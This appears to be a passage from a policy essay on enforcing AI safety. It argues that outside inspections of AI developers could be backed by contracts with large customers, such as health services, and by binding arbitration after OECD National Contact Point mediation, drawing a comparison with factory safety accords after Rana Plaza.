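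The other conditions are mostly missing. No AI accident has yet killed people on the scale of Rana Plaza, and inspectors have no equivalent of a building code for frontier models. There is also no obvious partner for the contract. Unlike the brands, which were policing their suppliers, developers would be agreeing to let others police them. Cloud companies could in theory refuse computing power to a developer that failed an inspection, much as the brands cut off unsafe factories, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models and have invested in other developers.

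Large customers are more promising partners. A group of health services could require a developer, in their contracts, to accept outside inspections, repair the faults inspectors find and submit to arbitration if it does not. They would have the money to bring a case and a direct interest in preventing attacks on hospitals. The White House Accord, by contrast, gives customers and victims no right to take a developer to arbitration.

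An NCP could help with a small version of this. The Guidelines don't prevent the two sides in a mediation from making their settlement a binding contract with an arbitration clause, and the Hague Rules on Business and Human Rights Arbitration (2019) already provide procedures for such disputes. If OpenAI settled the Medicare complaint on those terms and later failed to warn Australia of another breach, the privacy group could take the company to arbitration without going back to the NCP. OpenAI would have to agree to the clause, and it would probably want something in return.
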